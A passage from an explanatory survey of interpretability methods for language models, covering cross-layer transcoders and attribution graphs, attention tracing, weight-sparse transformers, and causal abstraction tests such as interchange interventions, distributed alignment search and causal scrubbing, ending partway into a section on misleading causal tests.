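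JumpReLU sets any number below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The encoder matrix determines what each feature responds to, and the decoder matrices determine what it adds to the output. Training penalises active features, as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

The cross-layer design is useful because models often strengthen the same feature over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this path into features in layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but they mean the substitute model is wired differently from the original.

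The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in the research model, its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Errors accumulate because those in early layers distort the inputs to later ones.

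The substitute model gives a different answer from the original half the time, which limits its use as an explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record each MLP block's output at each position, and add the difference between that output and the transcoder's prediction to the substitute as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at their values from that run. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and output scores exactly. But the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the copy works the same way as the original.

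### From the replacement model to a graph

In the local replacement model, only the features themselves are nonlinear. Everything between them is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its direct connections to the target. These run through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but not through other features.

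Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 at the position of "Dallas" and writes the vector (2, 1) for each unit of activation. An attention head moves this vector to the last position, changing it only by multiplying it by an attention weight of 0.5. A "say Austin" feature there has the encoder vector (0.3, 0.4). The connection strength is 0.5 × (2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4) = 0.5, so the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. With some other invented inputs, the full list for "say Austin" might be:

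| Source | Activation | Connection strength | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Say Houston" | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.3 |

The edges add up to 3, which is the input to JumpReLU. If the threshold is below 3, "say Austin" has an activation of 3, and the edges in the table account for all of it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. In the example, the absolute values add up to 4, so "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin" and the error term supplies 7.5%. The algorithm then multiplies these shares along each path from a node to the output and adds the results to get the node's total influence. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of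 the influence typically makes the graph ten times smaller.

The graph can still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers label the features by reading the texts that activate them most strongly and checking which tokens they promote. They then group features with the same role into supernodes. For example, on one prompt that called for an acronym, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but they had the same role because all that mattered was that the word began with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, so the final diagram depends partly on the researcher's judgement.

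Labels can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe two features that both seemed to represent green and were both active on a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the question was about the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Examining a feature's connections can therefore reveal differences that its label does not show.

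### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The standard example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

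The graph contained the two-step route. "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, "capital" features promoted "say a capital" features, and both "Texas" and "say a capital" promoted "say Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut, so the model seems to combine reasoning with association.

After settling on labels and groups for the features, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital" itself, the model no longer answered with capitals.

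They also swapped one state for another. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the inhibition tests because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't explain the result either. Some swaps needed larger activations, particularly those that replaced Texas with something other than a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features used in these swaps fit less naturally into the circuit.

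Some of the confirmations in these experiments are weak evidence. An intervention holds the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so its effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. Only its effects on later features and on the model's answer can disagree with the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also usually intervened on whole groups of features and chose the layer where the effect was largest, so their tests are rather coarse.

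More systematic checks gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of ablating the earlier feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged considerably over subsequent layers, so a single step in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of steps.

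### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Freezing attention leaves one of the biggest gaps in the explanation. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question, the graph can show that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified B as the right answer.

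Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. An attention score, before softmax, multiplies the residual stream at one position by the residual stream at another. If both are sums of features, the score splits into a contribution from each pair:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

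Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the position the head attends from, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at a position it might attend to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge to identify which scores to examine.

In the Sally example, one set of heads matched "first name" features at "Sally" with features for a title at the preceding "Aunt", which marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the relevant heads calculated their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice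 example, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice.

To keep track of individual heads, the extension by Kamath and colleagues replaces the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. As a result, effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the original prompt. Softmax also makes a head's attention to one position depend on its scores for all the others. The method gives the scores for every position, but researchers still have to search by hand for why a head didn't attend somewhere else.

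Error terms leave another gap, because they affect later nodes but have no inputs of their own. Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt in scrambled letters that asked for malware, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the features behind the refusal.

The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. If the model invents a fact about someone, explaining the error may require knowing why those features were off. Ameisen and colleagues look for such features by comparing prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the made-up "Michael Batkin".

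Even a complete graph would explain only one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers at five organisations, compares attribution graphs to execution traces, which record a program's steps on a particular input. The Dallas graph can show how the model reached "Austin" without showing how it stores facts in general. To find a general algorithm, researchers have to work out what the graphs for many related prompts have in common.

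### How much of the graph is readable

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, averaged over nodes weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term. The replacement score is usually lower because errors can enter at every step. If 10% of every node's input comes from errors and every path has three steps, the completeness score is 0.9 and the replacement score is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

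In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to raise both scores on Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. Their transcoder ranks the features from all layers together and keeps the 360 strongest for each token, so it can use more features in the middle layers, where MLP outputs are hardest to predict. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports higher scores for smaller models. It also keeps the compute needed for training fairly low, with a transcoder for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 taking 17 hours on eight GPUs.

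| Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer, one example prompt (Ameisen and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Cross-layer, same prompt (Ameisen and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Cross-layer with JumpReLU, Qwen3-8B-Base (Zhuo and colleagues) | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-layer TopK, Qwen3-8B-Base (Zhuo and colleagues) | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Cross-layer, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B (*CLT-Forge*) | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

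These figures come from different models and prompts, so they can be safely compared only within a paper. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiment, the new method left 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for JumpReLU, but improved the replacement score by less than 0.03. Nearly 40% of the influence on the output still passed through at least one error term.

### The right output by the wrong mechanism

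A transcoder that predicted every MLP output perfectly would get full marks on both scores, even if it calculated those outputs in a completely different way from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen. The original network calculates the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

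where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training data identical copies of one input, $p$, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognised $p$ and wrote out the whole answer at once. The original network has nothing of the kind, since it treats $p$ like any other input.

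The penalty on active features explains why, since the original method needs three active features to handle $p$, one for each nonzero input, while memorising $p$ takes only one. Suppose the memorising feature's activation is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2, with negative results set to zero. On $p$ it is 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is correct. If the second input changes from 1 to 0, the activation falls to 0, which also removes the feature's contribution to the first output. An attribution graph for $p$ would therefore show the second input affecting the first output, although the two are independent in the original network.

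Olah proposes fixing this by training the transcoder to match both the original's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. This eliminated the memorising feature, though it left some others slightly distorted. In a real model, a perfect match might not be desirable, because superposition would add responses unrelated to the features of interest.

Cross-layer transcoders can also hide the intermediate steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a small network that calculates a logical function in several steps. The transcoder can replace this chain of steps with direct links from the inputs to each later result. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the training penalty, whereas activating another feature for the intermediate step adds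 more.

Because of this bias, a graph that showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" might be leaving out a "Texas" step that the transcoder had skipped. The actual graph contained that step anyway, and the swap to California confirmed it in the original model. Finding an intermediate step is therefore better evidence than failing to find one.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Tracing the model's own neurons avoids both the error terms and the risk of an unfaithful substitute. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features were unfair because many used the numbers that an MLP block writes to the residual stream. They used the neuron activations inside the block instead, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP and found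 that neuron circuits could be as small and faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness when they set the rest to their average activations.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of the same model. Tracing found 257 influential neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

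The agreement is striking because the model and the units were both different. But Arora and colleagues were looking for the steps that Lindsey and colleagues had reported, and they set aside more than 90% of the neurons they found, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be. A diagram with few neurons can also still be complicated. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. RelP also freezes attention weights, so the neuron graphs can't show why a head attends to a particular word. Their main advantages are that they need no extra training and contain no error terms.

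### Models trained to have small circuits

Training might also prevent the tangle of connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which nearly every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and could be traced directly.

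The models learned to predict Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits from the full models severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

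One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both single and double quotes, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, to find the opening mark, and the second's as a value, to copy the mark's type to the end of the string. Unlike an ordinary attribution graph, this circuit explains why the head attends to the opening mark.

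Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the result is high enough. More tokens should dilute the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the best ordinary ones. They have also begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. The sparse model then serves as a readable replacement for the dense one, but like any replacement, it may not use the same mechanism as the original.

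Finding small circuits for chosen tasks also doesn't make the whole model readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero MLP weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters. A rule passed if it applied to at most half of the text, keeping the weight only where the rule applied preserved at least 75% of the weight's effect on predictions, and keeping it only in the rest of the text preserved at most 25%. On new text, the rules passed reliably for 15% of the weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and about 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in these sparse models still lack a simple description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

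## How do you test whether a network follows a given algorithm?

Circuits and attribution graphs describe which parts of a network affect its output. To test whether the network follows a particular algorithm, researchers first write down the algorithm and propose where in the network each step takes place. They then change the algorithm and the network in matching ways. If the proposal is right, the algorithm's answers and the network's answers change in the same way. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction.

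### Matching interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating its value from other variables. Both an algorithm and a neural network fit this description. The algorithm has a few variables with meaningful values, while the network has a variable for every activation. An alignment map connects the two by specifying which activations stand for each of the algorithm's variables and how to translate their values.

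Let $N$ be the network, $A$ the algorithm and $\tau$ the translation from the network's values to the algorithm's. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that the alignment map covers,

$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, then run the algorithm. Both must give the same result if the network follows the algorithm.

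Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A person might first work out $S = a + b$ and then add $c$. To test whether the network does the same, we need two inputs. We run the network on the base input, (1, 2, 3), and modify that run. The source input, (4, 5, 6), supplies a new value for $S$.

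In the algorithm, the base input gives $S = 3$ and the answer 6, while the source input gives $S = 9$. If we run the algorithm on the base input but set $S$ to 9, the answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. This is an interchange intervention. In the network, it is ordinary activation patching, applied to the activations that supposedly hold $S$. The difference is that we can use the algorithm to predict exactly what the patched network should answer. Here it should answer 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

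Suppose we have two small networks, each with two hidden units whose values the output adds together. In the left-first network, the first unit holds $a + b$ and the second holds $c$. In the right-first network, they hold $a$ and $b + c$. Both networks get every sum right, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. But if we patch the first unit, the left-first network outputs 9 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm does, while the right-first network outputs 4 + 5 = 9.

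Patching the other unit in the right-first network gives 1 + 11 = 12, which matches the algorithm's output, but only by coincidence. The match fails for a pair of inputs in the Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the method, which has the base (1, 3, 5) and the same source. For this pair, the algorithm gives 9 + 5 = 14, but the patched network gives 1 + 11 = 12. No other alignment map for this layer would work either. The inputs (4, 5, 6) and (4, 6, 5) produce identical activations in the right-first network, although $a + b$ is 9 for one and 10 for the other, so the layer doesn't contain $S$ in any form.

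### Interchange intervention accuracy

Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how often the two agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For a set $D$ of pairs of a base $x$ and a source $x'$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N_{h \leftarrow h(x')}(x) = A_{S \leftarrow S(x')}(x) \,\big]$$

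where $h$ is the part of the network aligned with $S$, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Five pairs are enough to see how the score works.

| Base | Source | Algorithm | Left-first, patching $a+b$ | Right-first, patching $a$ | Right-first, patching $b+c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| (1, 3, 5) | (4, 5, 6) | 14 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (5, 2, 7) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
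| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| (0, 1, 4) | (3, 3, 1) | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| IIA | | | 100% | 20% | 40% |

The wrong alignments score above zero because they give the same result as the right one for some pairs of inputs. Patching $a$ works whenever both inputs have the same $b$, and patching $b + c$ works whenever $a$ and $c$ change by the same amount from one input to the other. Over all million pairs of inputs with digits from 0 to 9, the scores in the last two columns would be 10% and 6.7%.

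These baselines can be much higher. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a patch that does nothing useful will often agree with the algorithm by chance, so an IIA of 60% may be no evidence that the network follows it. A perfect score for $S$ is also evidence about only one variable. To confirm the whole algorithm, we would also need to patch the unit for $c$, which should change 1 + 2 + 3 into 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, and patch both units together from different sources.

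### When no neuron holds the variable

The left-first network is unusually easy to test because it has a unit for each variable. In real networks, neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a variable is usually spread over many neurons. Testing every group of neurons quickly becomes impractical, since $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible groups. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the right unit may be a direction in the space of neuron activations rather than a group of neurons. Finding such directions requires training extra components on top of the network.

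Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with just two neurons. Their network calculates "$p$ and $q$", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

$$h_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are true. Suppose we align $h_1$ with $p$. For the base "false, true" and the source "true, true", setting $p$ to true in the algorithm makes the answer true. In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. The answer is still false, because 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26.

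The network stores $p$ and $q$ separately, but rotated by 20 degrees relative to its neurons. If we rotate the activations back, the first coordinate is exactly $p$ and the second is exactly $q$. We can then replace the first coordinate, rotate forward again and get 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is above zero. The algorithm was right, but we had tested it in the wrong coordinates.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span a candidate subspace for the variable $S$. With $h$ and $h'$ as the activations from the base and the source, the patched activation is

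$$\tilde{h} = h + QQ^\top (h' - h)$$

This takes the part of the activation inside the subspace from the source and leaves everything perpendicular to it as it was. The training then minimises

$$\sum_{(x,\,x')} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x),\; A_{S \leftarrow S(x')}(x)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to the answer the algorithm produces after the matching intervention. The network's weights are frozen throughout, and only the directions in $Q$ change. DAS therefore learns from counterfactual answers, such as 12 in the adding example, which differ from the labels the network saw in training.

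Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached an IIA of only 0.60, which would suggest that the network used a different algorithm, but DAS reached 1.00. When they replaced the learned directions with the closest whole neurons, IIA fell to 0.73.

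### Price tags in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues were the first to apply this method to a large language model, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it got 85% of these questions right.

They proposed four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly. One checks whether the price is above the lower bound and stores the result before checking the upper bound. Suppose the base input has a price of $2 and bounds of $3 and $8, and the source input has a price of $5 and bounds of $1 and $6. The stored value is "no" for the base and "yes" for the source. Moving the "yes" into the base should make the model accept the price of $2, because $2 is below the upper bound of $8.

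In ordinary DAS, researchers have to choose the size of the subspace. For an activation of 1,024 numbers, they would in principle have to try every size from 1 to 1,024. An extension called Boundless DAS learns the size as well. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the coordinate to take from the source, and gradually moves these weights to 0 or 1 during training. Wu and colleagues, who developed the extension, ran it at seven layers and at each token from the start of the price to the end of the prompt.

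| Proposed algorithm | Value to patch | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | That value, and whether the price is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

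The two boundary algorithms do far better than the others, and they are compatible, since the left-boundary version just leaves the second check unspecified. The IIA can exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 85% because a patch sometimes moves the model from a state that leads to a mistake into one that doesn't. The locations of the boundary checks are also plausible. They are easiest to find around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and later reappear at the last token, just before the answer. Each uses only 5 to 10% of the dimensions.

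The alignments also carried over to new prompts, which is more convincing than the scores. Wu and colleagues trained one on questions about the range $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to $2.51 to $5.51, where the IIA was 0.95. The IIA was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". A subspace that only pushed the model towards the word "Yes" should have failed the "True" or "False" test. Even on questions that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA was 0.71, so the model may go through the same steps and narrowly miss the right answer.

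The low scores for the other two algorithms are less conclusive, because DAS searches only for linear subspaces and could miss a midpoint that Alpaca represents in a strongly nonlinear way. Wu and colleagues therefore say that a failed search doesn't prove a structure is absent.

Researchers have since applied DAS to less artificial tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, which wrap round like the days of the week. The small transformer that learned clock arithmetic used waves, so the form of a task doesn't determine the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used DAS to study how models keep using the right pronoun for a person. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) searched every layer and every position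 in its sentence templates for single directions that control syntax. It scored each direction by how much patching it raised the probability of the source's answer relative to the base's. This score gives partial credit, while IIA counts only a match or a miss.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks whether the network gives the new answer that the hypothesis predicts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

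In the adding example, the hypothesis is that one unit depends only on $a + b$ and the other only on $c$. For the base (1, 2, 3), we can therefore replace the first unit's activation with its activation on any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8), and the second unit's with its activation on any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 9, 3). The left-first network still outputs 3 + 3 = 6, but the right-first network, whose units hold $a$ and $b + c$, outputs 3 + 12 = 15.

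The full method works backwards from the output. At each step, the hypothesis specifies which inputs to that step matter. For each input that matters, the method picks a random dataset example on which the corresponding variable has the same value, then repeats the procedure further back. For the other inputs, it takes activations from any random example. A single run may combine pieces of dozens of examples. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains, where 100% means the original loss and 0% the loss with shuffled labels.

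Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. This hypothesis, with an account of how the first two heads get their information, recovered 88% of the transformer's performance. Adding details about the third head's inputs reduced the figure to 72%, so some of those details were wrong or incomplete.

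The results for induction were worse at first. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. In the standard account, these heads match the current token against a record of each position's previous token. That hypothesis recovered only 35% in a two-layer model. Redwood Research then allowed the heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, added some routes through the first layer, and separately treated three heads that attend to repeated tokens. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%.

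Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which replacements to allow, and never intervenes on it. A hypothesis in which every part of the input matters to every step allows no real replacements, so it scores 100% even though it explains nothing. The score is therefore informative only if you also know how specific the hypothesis is. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, and it can't test a hypothesis if the dataset has no second example with the required value.

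One of the researchers later wrote that the team gave up interpretability partly because the poor scores made faithful explanations of anything but toy models seem out of reach. Two small case studies are too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as the revised induction hypothesis did much better than the original. Another commenter scrubbed the Fourier explanation of modular addition and found that it held up well.

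### Patching and circuits as special cases

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that most intervention methods test for some kind of causal abstraction. The methods differ in the high-level model they use, which is often much simpler than an algorithm.

| Method | High-level causal model | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | A chain: input, mediator, output | The input affects the output only through the mediator |
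| Concept erasure | Input, an on/off switch, output | Removing the concept damages the expected behaviour and nothing else |
| Circuit analysis | Input, an on/off switch, output | The behaviour survives cutting every connection outside the circuit |
| Causal scrubbing | Input, an on/off switch, output | The behaviour survives the permitted replacements |
| Distributed alignment search | An algorithm with meaningful variables | Patching a subspace has the same effect as changing a variable |

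Path patching can be described as two nested interchange interventions. The first computes the value the receiver would have if the sender alone changed, and the second inserts that value into a new run on the base input.

For a circuit, the switch is off when the network runs normally and on when the researcher has ablated everything outside the circuit. The high-level model specifies only that the chosen behaviour is the same in both positions. It has no variable for the subject, the repeated name or any other intermediate result, so the faithfulness score of the indirect object circuit doesn't test the algorithm that Wang and colleagues described. Their best evidence for the algorithm came from separate experiments, such as changing the position of the repeated name while keeping the name itself. These were effectively interchange interventions, though the researchers didn't call them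 that.

### What the test demands and what it leaves out

Causal abstraction starts with an interpretation, whereas circuit discovery searches first and interprets the result. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the work of causal abstraction as hypothesising a high-level model and then verifying it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues took their hypothesis from linguistics. They studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested whether these networks build up the answer phrase by phrase, as a tree-structured logic does. A network based on BERT, an early language model from Google, got 88% of a difficult test set right and partly followed the tree. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no sign of doing so.

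The main advantage of stating the algorithm beforehand, rather than labelling a graph afterwards, is that the test is easier to fail. But researchers can then confirm only the algorithms they thought to propose. If Alpaca had used some fifth method, the experiment would have produced four mediocre scores and no hint of what the fifth method was. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the network to follow the algorithm from the start, though this doesn't help with a network that someone else has already trained. In interchange intervention training, described by the Stanford AI Lab, a network learns from patched runs as well as ordinary ones, so the adding network would learn to answer 14 when 4 + 5 replaces 1 + 3.

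A successful alignment also doesn't show how the network computes the variable. In Alpaca, DAS located the answer to "is the price above the lower bound?" but not the procedure for comparing two decimals, which is arguably the hard part of the task. The adding network could get $a + b$ by adding or by looking it up in a table of 100 entries, and the IIA would be 100% either way.

DAS can find a variable at a place where the network hasn't computed it yet. Geiger, Wu and colleagues examined a BERT model that compared sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. They then searched inside that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into one part for each word. The model was storing both words there, and patching them had the same effect as patching the relation between them. In the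 network that compared pairs of objects, the same check failed to recover the identity of the first object, so that network seems to have computed whether the pair matched and discarded the objects. A high IIA alone wouldn't have distinguished these cases. It also doesn't guarantee that the alignment is the only one that works, or that a flexible search didn't create the effect.

IIA also compares only final answers, so an algorithm could include an extra step that never affects its output and still get a perfect score. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) goes further, dropping the algorithm's inner structure and using only the high-level model's output under an intervention. This makes hypotheses easier to write, but the test can then refute less of the algorithm.

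Finally, the result covers only the inputs that researchers tested. Wu and colleagues used prices below $10 and bounds between $2.50 and $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. The boundary algorithm also gives the right answer for a price of $40, but Alpaca might not. Explaining when and why Alpaca goes wrong would require an algorithm that makes the same mistakes.

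## When does a passed causal test mislead?

A network can give the predicted answer after every interchange intervention and still not use the algorithm's variable. The patch may affect the output through a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs, or the alignment map may be so flexible that it computes the algorithm itself. Both risks grow when researchers search for whichever patch works best, as they do in distributed alignment search (DAS).

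### A patch through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that copies its input. The network turns the input $x$ into three hidden activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it weren't. Only the third carries the input to the output.

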